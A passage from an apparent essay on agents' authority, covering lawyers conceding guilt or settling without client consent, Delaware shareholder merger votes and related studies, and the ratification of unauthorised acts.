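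The Ninth Circuit held that Mason's lawyer had effectively conceded guilt on the threats charge. She did not dispute that he had made the threats, and his own testimony that he was sober enough to understand events undermined her only remaining defence. By calling the shooting reckless, she had also conceded a separate charge of firing a gun negligently. Mason won a new trial on those two charges, unless the state chose to vacate his sentence for them. He lost on two more serious gun charges because his lawyer had challenged the bullet-casing evidence on those.

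*Mason* suggests a workable test, which is whether the lawyer leaves the client with a real defence consistent with his own story. The test might also explain *Rosemond*, where the intent to kill was open to dispute. But *Mason* is an unpublished Ninth Circuit decision, so it isn't binding precedent. The test also still lets a lawyer concede what the client most wants to deny.

Conceding a lesser charge raises the same problem. Judge Federico (2026) considered it in *United States v. Sago*, seven weeks before *Mason*. Kyle Sago shot an unarmed man in Tulsa, once in the chest and three times in the back. He agreed to plead guilty to second-degree murder, but the trial judge rejected the deal because the shooting looked premeditated. At trial, his lawyer told the jury that the only issue was the degree of murder. Sago testified that he had shot the man and had feared for his life. The jury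 convicted him of first-degree murder.

Sago later argued that his lawyer had conceded second-degree murder against his wishes. Federico, writing for the Tenth Circuit, found no sign in the record that Sago had objected at the time. Sago had twice tried to plead guilty to that crime and had never denied the shooting. He wanted to reduce the charge and disagreed with his lawyer only about how. This is a sensible use of the line between objectives and means, and it shows that the line can be more stable than Alito feared when the client's own conduct makes clear what he wants.

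### Insanity defences

A lawyer who argues insanity asks for an acquittal, so he doesn't concede legal guilt. But he usually admits that his client committed the act, and he tells the jury that the client was insane. Whether the client can forbid this defence depends on whether *McCoy* protects only the client's legal position or also his account of himself.

In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Read* (2019), Jonathan Read, who had been diagnosed with schizophrenia, faced a federal assault charge. He represented himself to avoid an insanity defence. The trial judge found his behaviour too bizarre for him to keep representing himself, appointed a lawyer over his objection, and let the lawyer argue insanity. The appeal court accepted the appointment but held that letting the lawyer argue insanity violated Read's rights. *Competence to Refuse an Insanity Defense*, a commentary in a psychiatry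 and law journal, describes Read as giving up a plausible defence for one "based in delusion and certain to fail".

The Ninth Circuit declined the government's request to create an exception for mentally ill defendants. It contrasted its ruling with *Hendricks v. People*, a 2000 Colorado decision that relied on a state statute to let a lawyer argue insanity when the client's reasons for refusing that defence failed a test of "basic rationality". Colorado's test would protect some clients from disastrous choices, but it would also require a judge to evaluate the client's reasons, which courts don't do when a defendant pleads guilty against good advice.

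The Supreme Court had a chance to consider the issue in October 2025, when Charles Crawford asked it to stop his execution in Mississippi. According to Sotomayor (2025), his lawyers knew that he objected but still told the jury he had killed the victim, and argued insanity. The state replied that the lawyers had been seeking his acquittal. Sotomayor called this argument "hair-splitting" because Crawford wanted to argue that he was innocent, not to win a technical acquittal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sotomayor Says Supreme Court Wrongly Allowed Man's Execution*.

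The Court refused to delay the execution, and Justices Kagan and Jackson joined Sotomayor's dissent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Crawford v. Mississippi*. The other justices did not necessarily accept the state's view of insanity defences, since Mississippi had also argued that Crawford's petition came too late. Sotomayor thought Crawford would probably have received a new trial if the Court had heard his case on direct appeal.

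### When the lawyer is right about the client's interests

Suppose denying everything gives a defendant a 1% chance of acquittal, a 4% chance of life in prison and a 95% chance of a death sentence. Admitting the killings removes any chance of acquittal but raises the chance of life in prison to 30%. Let freedom be worth 1 to him, execution 0, and life in prison *v*. Denial is worth 0.01 + 0.04*v* and admission is worth 0.3*v*, so he should admit the killings if *v* is greater than about 0.04.

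Most people would probably value life in prison far above that, so a lawyer who recommends the admission will usually be right. His experience helps him estimate the chances, but he can't learn from it what *v* is for this client, or how much the client would mind hearing his own lawyer call him a murderer. A client can therefore have the right to refuse a concession that probably serves his interests, and a lawyer who lacks the authority to concede doesn't gain it by showing that he chose well.

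McCoy fits this argument imperfectly. He said that the police had killed the victims, not that he valued a small chance of freedom more than his life, so he and English seem to have disagreed about the facts more than about which goals were worth pursuing. English also told the court several times that he doubted McCoy's competence. Alito had good reason to expect that such disputes would mostly involve irrational defendants.

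A rule that let lawyers override clients they disbelieve would also apply to an innocent client whose true story sounds absurd. Courts instead decide in advance whether the defendant can consult his lawyer with a reasonable degree of rational understanding. If he can, he is allowed to make a bad choice for bad reasons. This approach relies heavily on the competence examination, so if the examination is poor, the result will be too.

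### Clients who say nothing

Fourteen years before *McCoy*, Ginsburg wrote the Supreme Court's 8–0 opinion in *Florida v. Nixon* (2004). Joe Elton Nixon had confessed in detail to kidnapping a woman near Tallahassee and burning her to death. His public defender, Michael Corin, offered guilty pleas in exchange for a life sentence, but the prosecutors refused. Corin then decided to concede guilt at trial and argue for a life sentence. He explained the plan to Nixon at least three times, and Nixon neither approved nor objected. Corin went ahead, and the jury recommended death.

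The Florida Supreme Court ordered a new trial because it considered the concession equivalent to a guilty plea, which requires the defendant's explicit consent. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because a guilty plea is itself a conviction, whereas after Corin's concession the state still had to prove its case with admissible evidence. Corin could cross-examine witnesses, and Nixon kept his right to appeal. Nixon would therefore have to show under *Strickland* that the strategy was unreasonable.

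So a lawyer can't plead guilty for a silent client, but he may admit guilt to the jury if he has explained the plan and the plan is reasonable. When the client gives no direction, the lawyer follows his own view of the client's best interest, much as Ruth must when she doesn't know what Helen would want. There is a slight tension between Ginsburg's two opinions, because in *Nixon* she stressed how much of a real trial the defendant still gets after a concession, and in *McCoy* she stressed how likely a concession is to sway the jury.

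Nixon knew what his lawyer intended. The law is less clear about clients who don't. Sago claimed that nobody had told him about the concession, and Federico still required some sign of disagreement from the time of the trial. A client who first learns of the plan from his lawyer's opening statement would have to interrupt the proceedings, as McCoy did, and risk annoying the judge. Since lawyers have a duty to consult clients about important decisions, it would be fairer to count a client's silence against him only if his lawyer had told him about the plan beforehand. The Court also suggested in *Nixon* that a concession in an ordinary trial, with no separate hearing on a death sentence, "might present a closer question".

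These cases offer little help when the lawyer can't consult the client at all. A defendant who is too ill to understand his lawyer isn't competent to stand trial, so the court has to wait until he is. But an agent negotiating a deal before a deadline often can't make the other side wait.

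## Putting a merger to the shareholders

A board selling a company may have a hundred thousand shareholders to ask, so Delaware law lets it sign a merger agreement first and put the signed terms to a vote afterwards. The shareholders then judge a specific deal whose terms they know, much as a client judges a settlement offer. But the board chooses which deal they see and writes most of what they read about it, so they can have formal authority over a merger without much real authority.

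### A Delaware merger, step by step

Suppose a larger rival offers $30 a share in cash for Alder Foods, a Delaware company with 100 million shares trading at $22. Alder's chief executive hopes to work for the buyer, so the board asks three independent directors to negotiate.

The three can hire their own bankers and bargain over the price, but they can't approve the merger. Section 141(c)(2) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which covers companies formed since mid-1996 and older ones that opt in, bars a board committee from approving, or recommending to shareholders, anything the statute requires shareholders to approve, except the election or removal of directors. The agreement therefore goes back to the full board, which must adopt a resolution under section 251 approving it and declaring it advisable.

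Alder then has to give its shareholders at least 20 days' notice of a meeting. The Delaware Code requires the notice to contain a copy of the agreement or a brief summary of it. Because Alder is listed on a stock exchange, federal rules also require a proxy statement, a long document that explains how the parties reached the price and what the directors and executives stand to gain. Delaware's courts require directors to disclose every material fact when they ask shareholders to vote.

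The merger needs votes in favour from a majority of all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If holders vote 70 million of Alder's 100 million shares, the merger still needs more than 50 million in favour, which is over 71.4% of the votes cast. It would fail with 45 million in favour and 25 million against, even though 64% of the votes cast supported it. If holders voted only 60 million shares, the merger would need over 83.3% of them.

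Once the shareholders have adopted the agreement, the board can't accept a lower price without asking them again.

A shareholder who thinks $30 is too low can also ask the Delaware Court of Chancery, under section 262, to set the fair value of her shares. This right is called appraisal. To keep it, she must send Alder a written demand before the vote, not vote for the merger, and hold her shares until it takes effect. She may end up with less than $30, because the court leaves out any value that the merger itself creates. In *Verition v. Aruba Networks* (2019), the dissenting shareholders refused a deal at $24.67 a share, and the Delaware Supreme Court awarded them $19.10. Appraisal is generally unavailable when holders of listed shares receive only other listed shares in exchange.

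A dissenting shareholder may get more money through appraisal, but she can't use it to stop the merger or keep her stake in the company. A client who rejects a settlement keeps her claim, whereas Alder's minority shareholders must give up their shares if the majority votes yes.

### Deals that need no vote

Delaware waives the vote when the result is already clear. Under section 253 of the Delaware Code, a parent that owns at least 90% of each relevant class of a subsidiary's shares can merge with it without a vote by the remaining holders. Under section 251(h), a buyer that offers to buy a listed company's shares directly from its shareholders, and ends up with enough to win a vote, can complete the merger without holding one. In that case, each shareholder could at least refuse to sell.

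The target's shareholders typically vote on a buyout and the buyer's typically don't, which is why Rodrigues (2018), in *Does Shareholder Voting Matter?*, calls acquisitions a lopsided example of shareholder voting. Section 251 gives a vote to the shareholders of the companies that merge. Alder's buyer will probably create a new subsidiary to merge with Alder, whose only shareholder will be the buyer. Even in a direct merger, the buyer's shareholders have no vote if the buyer survives with its charter and existing shares unchanged and issues new shares equal to no more than 20% of those outstanding.

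Section 271 similarly requires a vote of the seller's shareholders, but not the buyer's, when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets. Shareholders of the seller who dissent have no appraisal rights unless its charter grants them.

This makes some sense, because Alder's shareholders are about to lose their company, while the buyer's shareholders will keep theirs with a food business added. But a buyer can ruin itself by overpaying, and its shareholders bear that loss.

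American stock exchanges partly fill the gap. They require a vote if a listed buyer pays for an acquisition by issuing new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones. A majority of the votes cast is enough to approve the proposal. A buyer that pays in cash can avoid the vote. In 2010 the American food company Kraft was bidding for Cadbury, a British chocolate maker, partly with new shares. Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, objected that the price was excessive. Kraft then changed the financing and no longer needed a vote, as Becht, Polo and Rossi recount in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* (2016).

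### What the voters and the board know

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a large majority of shareholders voted for a merger, but the Delaware Supreme Court gave their approval no weight. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. In September 1980 he proposed a price of $55 a share to the investor Jay Pritzker, when the shares had last closed at $37.25. The board listened to Van Gorkom for about twenty minutes and approved the sale after meeting for about two hours. The directors had no valuation of the company and had not read the agreement, which Van Gorkom signed that evening at the opera.

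Holders of 69.9% of the outstanding shares voted for the merger and holders of 7.25% voted against. When a shareholder sued, the directors argued that this vote cured any mistake they had made. The court disagreed by three to two, because nobody had told the shareholders how little the board knew about the company's value. It held that the directors had been grossly negligent.

The dissenters thought that experienced executives who knew the business well could recognise a good price, and $55 was 48% above the market price. They may have been right about the price, but a premium over the market doesn't show what a buyer would have paid, and the shareholders were relying on a board that hadn't tried to find out. In 1986 the Delaware legislature responded to the decision by allowing charters to protect directors from paying damages for careless mistakes. A clause of this kind protected the bank's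 directors in *Arnold*.

Since *Corwin v. KKR* (2015), a fully informed, uncoerced vote by disinterested shareholders usually protects directors from damages claims over a merger, if no controlling shareholder is on the other side of the deal. A vote won with a misleading proxy statement doesn't have this effect, which gives directors another reason to tell shareholders the truth.

A case about the video-game company Activision Blizzard concerned what a board has to see before it approves a deal. In January 2022 Activision's directors approved a draft agreement to sell the company to Microsoft for $68.7 billion. The draft was missing the company's post-merger charter and a disclosure letter, which lists exceptions to the promises in the agreement. The two sides had also not settled whether Activision could pay dividends while it waited for regulators to approve the deal, and the board left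 that to a committee. That April, shareholders cast more than 98% of their votes for the merger.

In *Sjunde AP-Fonden v. Activision Blizzard* (February 2024), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick allowed a Swedish pension fund's challenge to go ahead. She held that section 251 requires a board to approve at least an "essentially complete" agreement. Because she was deciding only whether the case could continue, she assumed that the fund's allegations were true. On those facts, the draft might not have qualified, the committee might have exceeded its powers, and the notice to shareholders might have been defective because the attached agreement lacked the new charter.

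The decision alarmed deal lawyers, because boards had routinely approved near-final drafts. Delaware's legislature added section 147, which took effect on 1 August 2024 and lets a board approve an agreement in final or "substantially final" form. According to the official explanation of the bill, a draft is substantially final if it contains all the material terms, or if the directors can determine them from other information they have. Under another new section, 268, disclosure schedules aren't part of the agreement unless it provides otherwise. Section 268 also lets the parties leave the new charter out of the agreement when the target's shareholders won't own stock in the surviving company.

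The change makes sense for most missing documents. Alder's directors can judge a $30 offer without a finished list of every lease the company has signed. The dividend question in *Activision* is harder, because dividends during a long regulatory review can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to shareholders. Section 147 still leaves courts to decide which terms are material, so a board takes a risk when it leaves an unsettled term to a committee.

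### Votes promised in advance

Shareholders can have all the facts about a merger and still have no decision left to make. NCS HealthCare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, was close to insolvency in 2002. Omnicare, a competitor, had offered to buy its assets in bankruptcy, which would have left the shareholders with nothing. Genesis, another company, offered to pay the creditors and give the shareholders some Genesis stock. Genesis had lost an earlier takeover contest to Omnicare, so it insisted on certainty that this deal would go through.

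The NCS board agreed to three terms. It promised to hold the shareholder vote even if it stopped recommending the merger. It gave up any right to cancel the deal for a better one. The chairman and the chief executive, who together held a majority of the votes, promised as shareholders to vote for Genesis. Omnicare then offered $3.50 a share in cash, more than twice the value of the Genesis offer. The board withdrew its recommendation, but the Genesis merger was still certain to pass.

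In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), the Delaware Supreme Court blocked a merger by three to two. The NCS board had agreed to put the merger to a shareholder vote, and two shareholders who held most of the votes had already committed to support it. The court held that these commitments together were coercive and left the other shareholders no real choice. Directors owe duties to shareholders until the vote, so the board needed a "fiduciary out", a clause that would let it escape the agreement if a better offer came.

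Chief Justice Veasey, joined by Justice Steele, argued in dissent that the board had searched carefully and had only one firm offer that paid the shareholders anything. Omnicare's last proposal before the signing still depended on an inspection of NCS's books. If the board had refused Genesis's terms, Genesis might have left, leaving Omnicare with no competitor to outbid. Two shareholders who together hold a majority of the votes can also normally vote as they like. Veasey thought that always requiring a fiduciary out would make buyers like Genesis less willing to rescue companies like NCS.

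Omnicare eventually paid $5.50 a share. The NCS shareholders did better with the lock removed, but that doesn't refute the dissent, because nobody can count the bids that buyers never make because they can't be certain of a deal. The dissent's argument is strongest for a company like NCS, with no money and one serious bidder. Alder's board would have much less excuse for a lock, since its shareholders could reject the merger and still own a healthy company.

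Companies have since found a way to get nearly the same certainty. In *OPENLANE* (2011), the directors signed a merger agreement without a fiduciary out, and holders of a majority of the shares approved it in writing the next day. The Court of Chancery declined to block the deal because those holders had made no binding commitment to approve it. The distinction is small. It ensures that the majority approve an agreement that already exists, but the one-day gap does little for the minority.

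### One investor's permission

A company can also give one shareholder power over the board before any merger is proposed. Kenneth Moelis got this power when he took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public in 2014. According to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), he held 96.8% of the voting power, and a separate agreement barred the board from making major decisions without his approval. The agreement covered eighteen kinds of decision, including mergers.

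A Delaware merger has to start with a board resolution, so such an agreement can keep a deal from reaching the shareholders. This made little difference in 2014, because Moelis could have voted down any merger anyway, but it would matter more as his share of the votes fell.

In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that the approval rights were void under section 141(a), which puts the board in charge of the company's business unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The company had put these rights in a contract rather than in its charter. The ruling cast doubt on thousands of similar agreements with founders and private equity firms, according to Neff, Gerber and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*.

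The legislature again responded quickly, with section 122(18), which also took effect on 1 August 2024. It lets a company contract with current or prospective shareholders to restrict its own actions or to require someone's approval for them. The company must get something in return, and the board decides how much is enough. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* notes that what the company gets can include a shareholder doing something or refraining from it. The contract can't contain terms that would be unlawful in a charter, and directors keep their fiduciary duties when they sign it and act under it.

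Shareholders still lose a say, because section 122(18) lets a board give one investor a veto over mergers without asking the others. The board can grant the veto by contract, whereas changing the charter after a company goes public normally takes a shareholder vote.

The new section did not apply to the Moelis case, which was already on appeal. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the 2024 ruling because the pension fund that challenged the agreement had sued too late. The fund bought its shares in November 2014 and sued in March 2023, and the court treated three years as the appropriate limit. A void act can be challenged at any time, so the court first had to decide whether the agreement's terms were void or voidable, meaning valid until someone successfully challenges them. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that the test is whether the company had any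 lawful way to achieve the same result. Moelis & Company could have put the approval rights in its charter, so they were at most voidable.

The court didn't decide whether the agreement was valid when the company signed it, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) adds that the court avoided the substance of section 122(18). Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) expects the ruling to make challenges to the validity of such agreements harder in practice. An investor may not notice an approval right until the founder uses it to stop a merger, and by then three years may have passed.

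### Evidence from Britain's 25% rule

Shareholders almost never reject a merger. This could mean that they approve whatever the board gives them, or that boards only propose deals they expect to pass. Vote counts are consistent with both explanations, so economists have compared acquisitions that needed a vote with similar ones that didn't. The two main studies concern the buyer's shareholders, and therefore don't directly test the vote that section 251 gives Alder's shareholders.

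Until 2024, a British company with a premium listing needed its shareholders' approval for an unusually large purchase. The rule compared the target with the buyer on several measures, which in most years were assets, profits, price and total capital. If any ratio exceeded 25%, the buyer had to hold a vote. A company worth £1 billion could spend £240 million without a vote if the other ratios were also below the limit, but needed one to spend £260 million. The rule applied even if the buyer paid in cash, whereas Kraft could avoid a vote that way.

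Becht and colleagues studied a random half of the acquisitions by companies on the London exchange's main market between 1992 and 2010, leaving out financial firms and very small deals. Of the 1,264 deals in the sample, 383 required a vote. For each deal, they measured the change in the buyer's share price over the three days around the announcement, minus the market's movement. Buyers that needed a vote gained 2.5% on average, and the others gained 0.8%. The first group gained $13.6 billion in total and the second lost $3 billion, so some large buyers in the second group must have done badly.

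Deals that needed a vote were also larger relative to the buyer, which could explain the difference. The researchers therefore looked at targets priced between 15% and 35% of the buyer's market value. Among these deals, buyers that needed a vote gained 3%, compared with 0.8% for the rest. In their most careful test, they took the largest of the four ratios for each deal and found that returns jumped where it passed 25%. Buyers and targets on either side of that threshold looked alike in other respects.

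Shareholders didn't reject any deal in the sample. The researchers think the prospect of a vote discouraged executives from overpaying. The insurer Prudential's attempt to buy AIG's Asian business in 2010 shows how this can happen, though financial firms weren't in the main sample. Prudential's shares fell 22% in two days relative to the market, and investors' opposition forced it to lower its offer. AIG refused the lower price, and Prudential's shares recovered almost completely.

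The evidence on prices is weaker than that on returns. Among listed targets near the 25% line, buyers that needed a vote paid an average of 33.3% above the market price, and the others paid 52.5%. But this gap comes from few deals and was significant only at the 10% level. Across all listed targets, the median premium was higher in the deals that needed a vote.

The jump at 25% is good evidence that the vote itself helped buyers' shareholders, because a company just above the threshold otherwise has little reason to do better than one just below it. It is weaker evidence about very large or very small acquisitions. If the vote mainly lowered the prices buyers paid, much of their gain was the sellers' loss. The researchers acknowledge that their results show little about the benefit to society.

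### American buyers that avoid a vote

American companies have more room to avoid a shareholder vote. *Vote Avoidance and Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Li, Liu and Wu, 2018) examines 5,223 acquisitions between 1995 and 2015 in which the buyer paid at least partly in shares. An unusual number of the deals that combined cash and shares fell just below the 20% limit, but there was no such cluster among deals paid for only in shares.

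Suppose a buyer worth $1 billion wants to spend $250 million. If it pays entirely in new shares, it issues 25% of its existing share count and needs a vote, but paying $60 million in cash reduces that to 19% and avoids the vote. The study treated such mixed-payment deals as vote avoidance and compared them with all-share deals above the limit. Buyers that avoided a vote had announcement returns at least 3 percentage points lower, or about $96 million for the average buyer in the sample, and paid higher premiums. They had also issued more stock and paid out less to shareholders in the preceding year, which gave them the cash.

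This comparison doesn't prove that skipping the vote caused the losses. Managers who avoid votes may be worse at choosing acquisitions, and a company may pay cash for ordinary reasons. Buyers avoided votes more often when they had few institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, and when they had plenty of cash flow but limited prospects for growth.

For a better test, the researchers turned to deals paid entirely in shares. The buyer can't precisely control how many shares it issues, because it has to negotiate the price and the target's employees may hold options that turn into shares. Deals just above and just below 20% should therefore be similar. Returns were 4.3 percentage points higher above 20%, or about $140 million for an average buyer. Other versions of the estimate were as high as 6.9 points.

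Almost all of this benefit appeared at companies with high institutional ownership. A vote probably disciplines executives more when the voters can afford to analyse a complicated deal or will pay someone to do it. Those companies also had better profits relative to assets in the three years after the deal, so the vote may have led buyers to choose better targets as well as pay less. The British study found no sign that the vote changed which deals went ahead.

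The size of the American effect is uncertain. A simpler regression gave 2.9 points for deals that issued between 14% and 26% in new shares, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the sample included every all-share deal below 35%. The researchers had good reason to concentrate on deals near the limit, but their result may not apply to a very large company, which could make an enormous acquisition while issuing far less than 20% in new shares.

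### Why Britain dropped the vote

On 29 July 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's stock markets, replaced the mandatory shareholder vote on large transactions with a duty to publish information about the deal. The target's shareholders still decide whether to sell.

The FCA's *Primary Markets Effectiveness Review* (2023), the consultation paper setting out the detailed plan, blamed the vote for putting British buyers at a disadvantage. A company selling a subsidiary by auction wants a buyer that can commit, but a British bidder had to make its offer conditional on a shareholder vote some weeks later. Although shareholders nearly always approved such deals, companies and their advisers said that sellers left British bidders off their shortlists, or made them pay more and promise large fees if the deal fell through.

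Pension funds and asset managers strongly opposed the change. They told the FCA that the prospect of a vote disciplined directors, and that small investors would lose their only real chance to object, since companies consult large investors privately. The FCA replied that these same funds and managers invested heavily in foreign companies that didn't have to hold such votes, and that the requirement hadn't made British shares worth more. The FCA's *Primary Markets Effectiveness Review* (2024), which contains the final rules, accepted that removing the requirement would take away a tool investors found attractive and would probably affect their risk. But the FCA preferred to make boards responsible for their own decisions, and pointed out that shareholders could still remove directors or sell their shares.

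The FCA and the economists disagree less about the facts than about how to interpret them. Becht and colleagues found that 16 buyers subject to the rule withdrew because a rival offered more, and in 14 of those contests the winner faced no such vote. They took this as a sign that the vote kept buyers from overpaying. The FCA sees a British company losing to a foreign bidder as part of the problem. The number of lost auctions can't show which view is right, because that depends on whether the winners paid too much.

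The study also had no data on deals in which a seller never invited the British company to bid. If sellers had often excluded buyers because of the vote, there should have been fewer deals just above 25% than just below, but the researchers found no such drop. That is some evidence against the FCA's view, though the test covered only announced deals. The FCA's point about foreign investment is weaker. A pension fund may buy American shares because American companies are growing faster, and still want a vote on acquisitions at home.

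Britain kept the shareholder vote for reverse takeovers, in which the target is at least as large as the buyer or the deal fundamentally changes the buyer's business. It also kept the vote on leaving the stock exchange. One respondent asked for a vote on sales of more than 75% of the company, but the FCA didn't add one. A Delaware company would need shareholder approval under section 271 if such a sale covered substantially all of its assets.

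The FCA plans a formal review in 2029, five years after the change, though it says it will act sooner if it sees serious problems. Researchers can use the change to test the earlier findings. If the vote caused the jump in returns at 25%, the jump should have disappeared for deals announced under the new rules, and buyers just above the old limit should be paying higher premiums. Collecting enough deals to tell may take a long time, since Becht and colleagues' most careful test used only 174 deals over nineteen years.

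## When an agent agrees without authority

Suppose the saleswoman's lawyer can't reach her before the evening deadline and accepts the $140,000 anyway. She hears about it the next morning and still wants her trial. Whether the employer can hold her to the deal depends on these questions:

1. Did the lawyer have actual authority?
2. If not, did he have apparent authority?
3. If he had neither, has she ratified the deal since?
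4. If the deal binds her, does some other rule let her out of it?

The lawyer had no actual authority to settle, because the client had neither accepted the offer nor named an amount she would accept. American courts disagree about whether a lawyer in this situation has apparent authority, which would bind the client anyway. If she is bound, she can escape the settlement only on a ground that would undo any contract, such as fraud by the employer. If she isn't bound, she needs no such ground, but she must return any money she has received.

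### Approving the deal afterwards

The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the Restatement's definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Ratification gives the act the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. The saleswoman could ratify the settlement by telling the employer she accepts it, or by banking the cheque when she knows what it is for.

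She has to know what she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. Suppose her lawyer tells her about the $140,000 but not about a clause that bars her from working for a competitor for a year. If she banks the cheque and then discovers the clause, the settlement doesn't bind her. Section 4.06 of the Restatement protects her because she didn't realise she was missing a material fact. It wouldn't protect a client who knew she hadn't seen the terms and approved them anyway. A principal also can't ratify an act by approving whatever the agent may have done, without identifying the act.

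Under § 4.07, ratification has to cover the whole transaction. The saleswoman can't keep the money and reject the clause about competitors.

Ratification also has to come in time. Under § 4.05, a principal can no longer ratify once the other party has said it is withdrawing, or once circumstances have changed so much that holding that party to the deal would be unfair. For example, if an agent sells a house without authority and the house burns down, the owner can't then approve the sale and demand the price. Without this limit, a principal could wait to see how an unauthorised deal turned out, keep the profitable ones and reject the rest. The principal still has some of that advantage, because the other party may not know it needs to withdraw.

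A principal's silence can amount to approval. In *Hallock v. State* (1984), New York had taken land from two owners, and their lawyer settled their claim in a way they had told him not to. One owner was at the settlement conference and said nothing, and the other waited two months before objecting. The court held the second owner to the settlement. Rasmusen (2003) treats the case as ratification in *Agency Law and Contract Formation* but concedes that it could equally be apparent authority or estoppel.

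Estoppel stops a principal from denying an agent's authority when she carelessly let a third party believe the agent had it. Under § 2.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the third party must also have changed position because of that belief, for example by shipping goods. Rasmusen adds that the third party can recover only the losses caused by relying on the deal, and that the principal can't use estoppel to enforce the deal herself. Ratification is more useful to her because it binds both sides.

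According to the old treatise excerpted in Chest of Books' *Defences Of Agents Against Their Principals Continued*, a principal can ratify a voidable act, which is valid until someone successfully challenges it, but not a void one. If a sister writes and signs her brother's will without the formalities the law requires, he can't make it valid by telling her he likes it, and has to make a will himself.

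### Defective corporate acts in Delaware

The distinction between void and voidable acts caused serious trouble for companies. In *STAAR Surgical v. Waggoner* (1991), a company issued preferred shares to two people who had guaranteed its debts, but its board never properly adopted the document that created those shares. The Delaware Supreme Court held the shares void. Although the holders had taken a real financial risk for the company, fairness to them couldn't make up for the missing step.

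Sections 204 and 205 of Delaware's corporation statute, in force since 2014, allow companies to repair such mistakes. Under § 204, the board passes a resolution that identifies the defective act, its date and what was wrong with its authorisation, and approves its ratification. If the act needed a shareholder vote, the ratification generally needs one too. The repaired act counts as valid from its original date. Anyone challenging the ratification normally has 120 days to do so. Under § 205, the Court of Chancery can itself validate an act, taking into account whether the company believed it had followed the rules and whether validation would hurt anyone.

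A board that discovers it approved an incomplete merger agreement, as in *Activision*, could use these sections. But a company can't use them to turn a refusal into consent. In *Nguyen v. View, Inc.* (2017), a founder who held most of a company's common shares withdrew his consent to a new round of financing, and the company completed it anyway. It later tried to ratify the financing under § 204. The Court of Chancery refused because the required approval was missing through the founder's deliberate choice, not a clerical error.

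The same distinction would be useful outside company law. A principal who would have signed the right form is in a different position from one who refused, even if the paperwork looks equally incomplete.

### Clients who never agreed to settle

Pennsylvania doesn't let a lawyer bind a client to a settlement through apparent authority. Nigro (2005) wrote the state Supreme Court's leading opinion in *Reutzel v. Douglas*. A car crash had left Rozanna Reutzel paraplegic, and a surgeon then misplaced a screw in her spine. She and her husband sued him and the hospital. In July 2002 their lawyer left the hospital's lawyer a voicemail offering to settle the case for $100,000, but added, "I don't have client consent".

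A week later, the surgeon's insurance agent told the Reutzels' lawyer that he had authority to pay the $100,000. The lawyer then said that he was losing control of his client and would need more. The defendants sued to enforce the deal, and two lower courts sided with them because they thought the defendants had reasonably relied on the lawyer. The Supreme Court reversed. Nigro reasoned that people who settle give up substantial legal rights and should only do so knowingly, so the lawyer needs the client's express authority.

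The court in *Reutzel v. Douglas* could have decided the case without such a broad rule, because the lawyer had told the other side that he lacked his client's consent. Eakin (2005) agreed with the result but objected for that reason that the majority had gone too far. *Hannington*, which Nigro rejected as a misstatement of the law, is a harder case for the rule. A doctoral student's lawyer told the University of Pennsylvania's lawyer that his client had accepted the terms, sent over a final agreement and informed the court. The student then refused to sign. The university had no warning that the student might not have agreed, yet under *Reutzel* the lawyer's word wouldn't have been enough to bind him.

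Pennsylvania courts still apply the rule. In Pellegrini (2023), Christopher Driscoll was negotiating to sell his shares in a restaurant to his co-owner. Driscoll's lawyer sent a marked-up draft, and the buyer's lawyer accepted it. The trial court enforced the agreement without deciding whether Driscoll had authorised it. The appeal court sent the case back because that was the main factual dispute, according to Marshall Dennehey's *Superior Court Yes We Actually Mean Actual Authority for an Actual Settlement*.

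Georgia protects the opposing party when a client denies authorizing a settlement. In *Brumbelow v. Northern Propane Gas Co* (1983), the plaintiff's lawyer had accepted an offer, and she denied consenting. Clarke, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of Georgia, held that an opponent may deal with a lawyer "as if with the client" unless it knows of an express limit on the lawyer's authority. An oral agreement binds the client as long as nobody disputes its existence or terms, even if the opponent hasn't yet relied on it, and the client's remedy is to sue the lawyer. A federal court in Georgia quoted the rule in 2025, according to Go Syfert's *Brumbelow v. N. Propane Gas Co*.

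Georgia also forbade lawyers to settle without their clients' authorisation, so it enforced agreements that its own rules prohibited. Parness and Bartlett report that the Indiana Supreme Court explained this combination by saying that the ethics rules govern the lawyer's relationship with the client, while authority concerns outsiders. That is coherent, but it is harder to justify under the Restatement, which requires apparent authority to rest on something the principal did. A client who hires a lawyer shows that he may negotiate for her, but if every lawyer knows that clients decide whether to settle, it is less clear that hiring him shows he may accept an offer.

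English law goes almost as far as Georgia's. In *Waugh v. Clifford* (1982), buyers of badly built houses sued the builder, who offered to buy the houses back at a price set by a valuer. The builder told an employee of its solicitors that it wouldn't accept the valuer the buyers had proposed, but the message didn't reach the negotiating solicitor, who agreed to that valuer. The Court of Appeal held the builder to the agreement.

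Lord Justice Brightman distinguished between the authority a client gives his solicitor and the authority the opponent can assume the solicitor has. The opponent can assume the solicitor has authority to agree to any settlement, whatever the amount, unless it includes something "collateral to the suit". A term isn't collateral just because a court couldn't have ordered it. A solicitor who gives away far too much may therefore breach his duty to his client and still bind the client to the settlement. *Compromise of Action by Counsel* (1989) argues that English barristers have even more power, because their implied authority to settle is nearly absolute.

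Lawyers settled many cases in court or in chambers with no client present, and Brightman didn't want them to have to demand a company's seal or its private letters each time. That was a good reason to let opponents rely on a solicitor in 1982, but it is less persuasive when a client can confirm a settlement by phone in two minutes.

### What the agent owes

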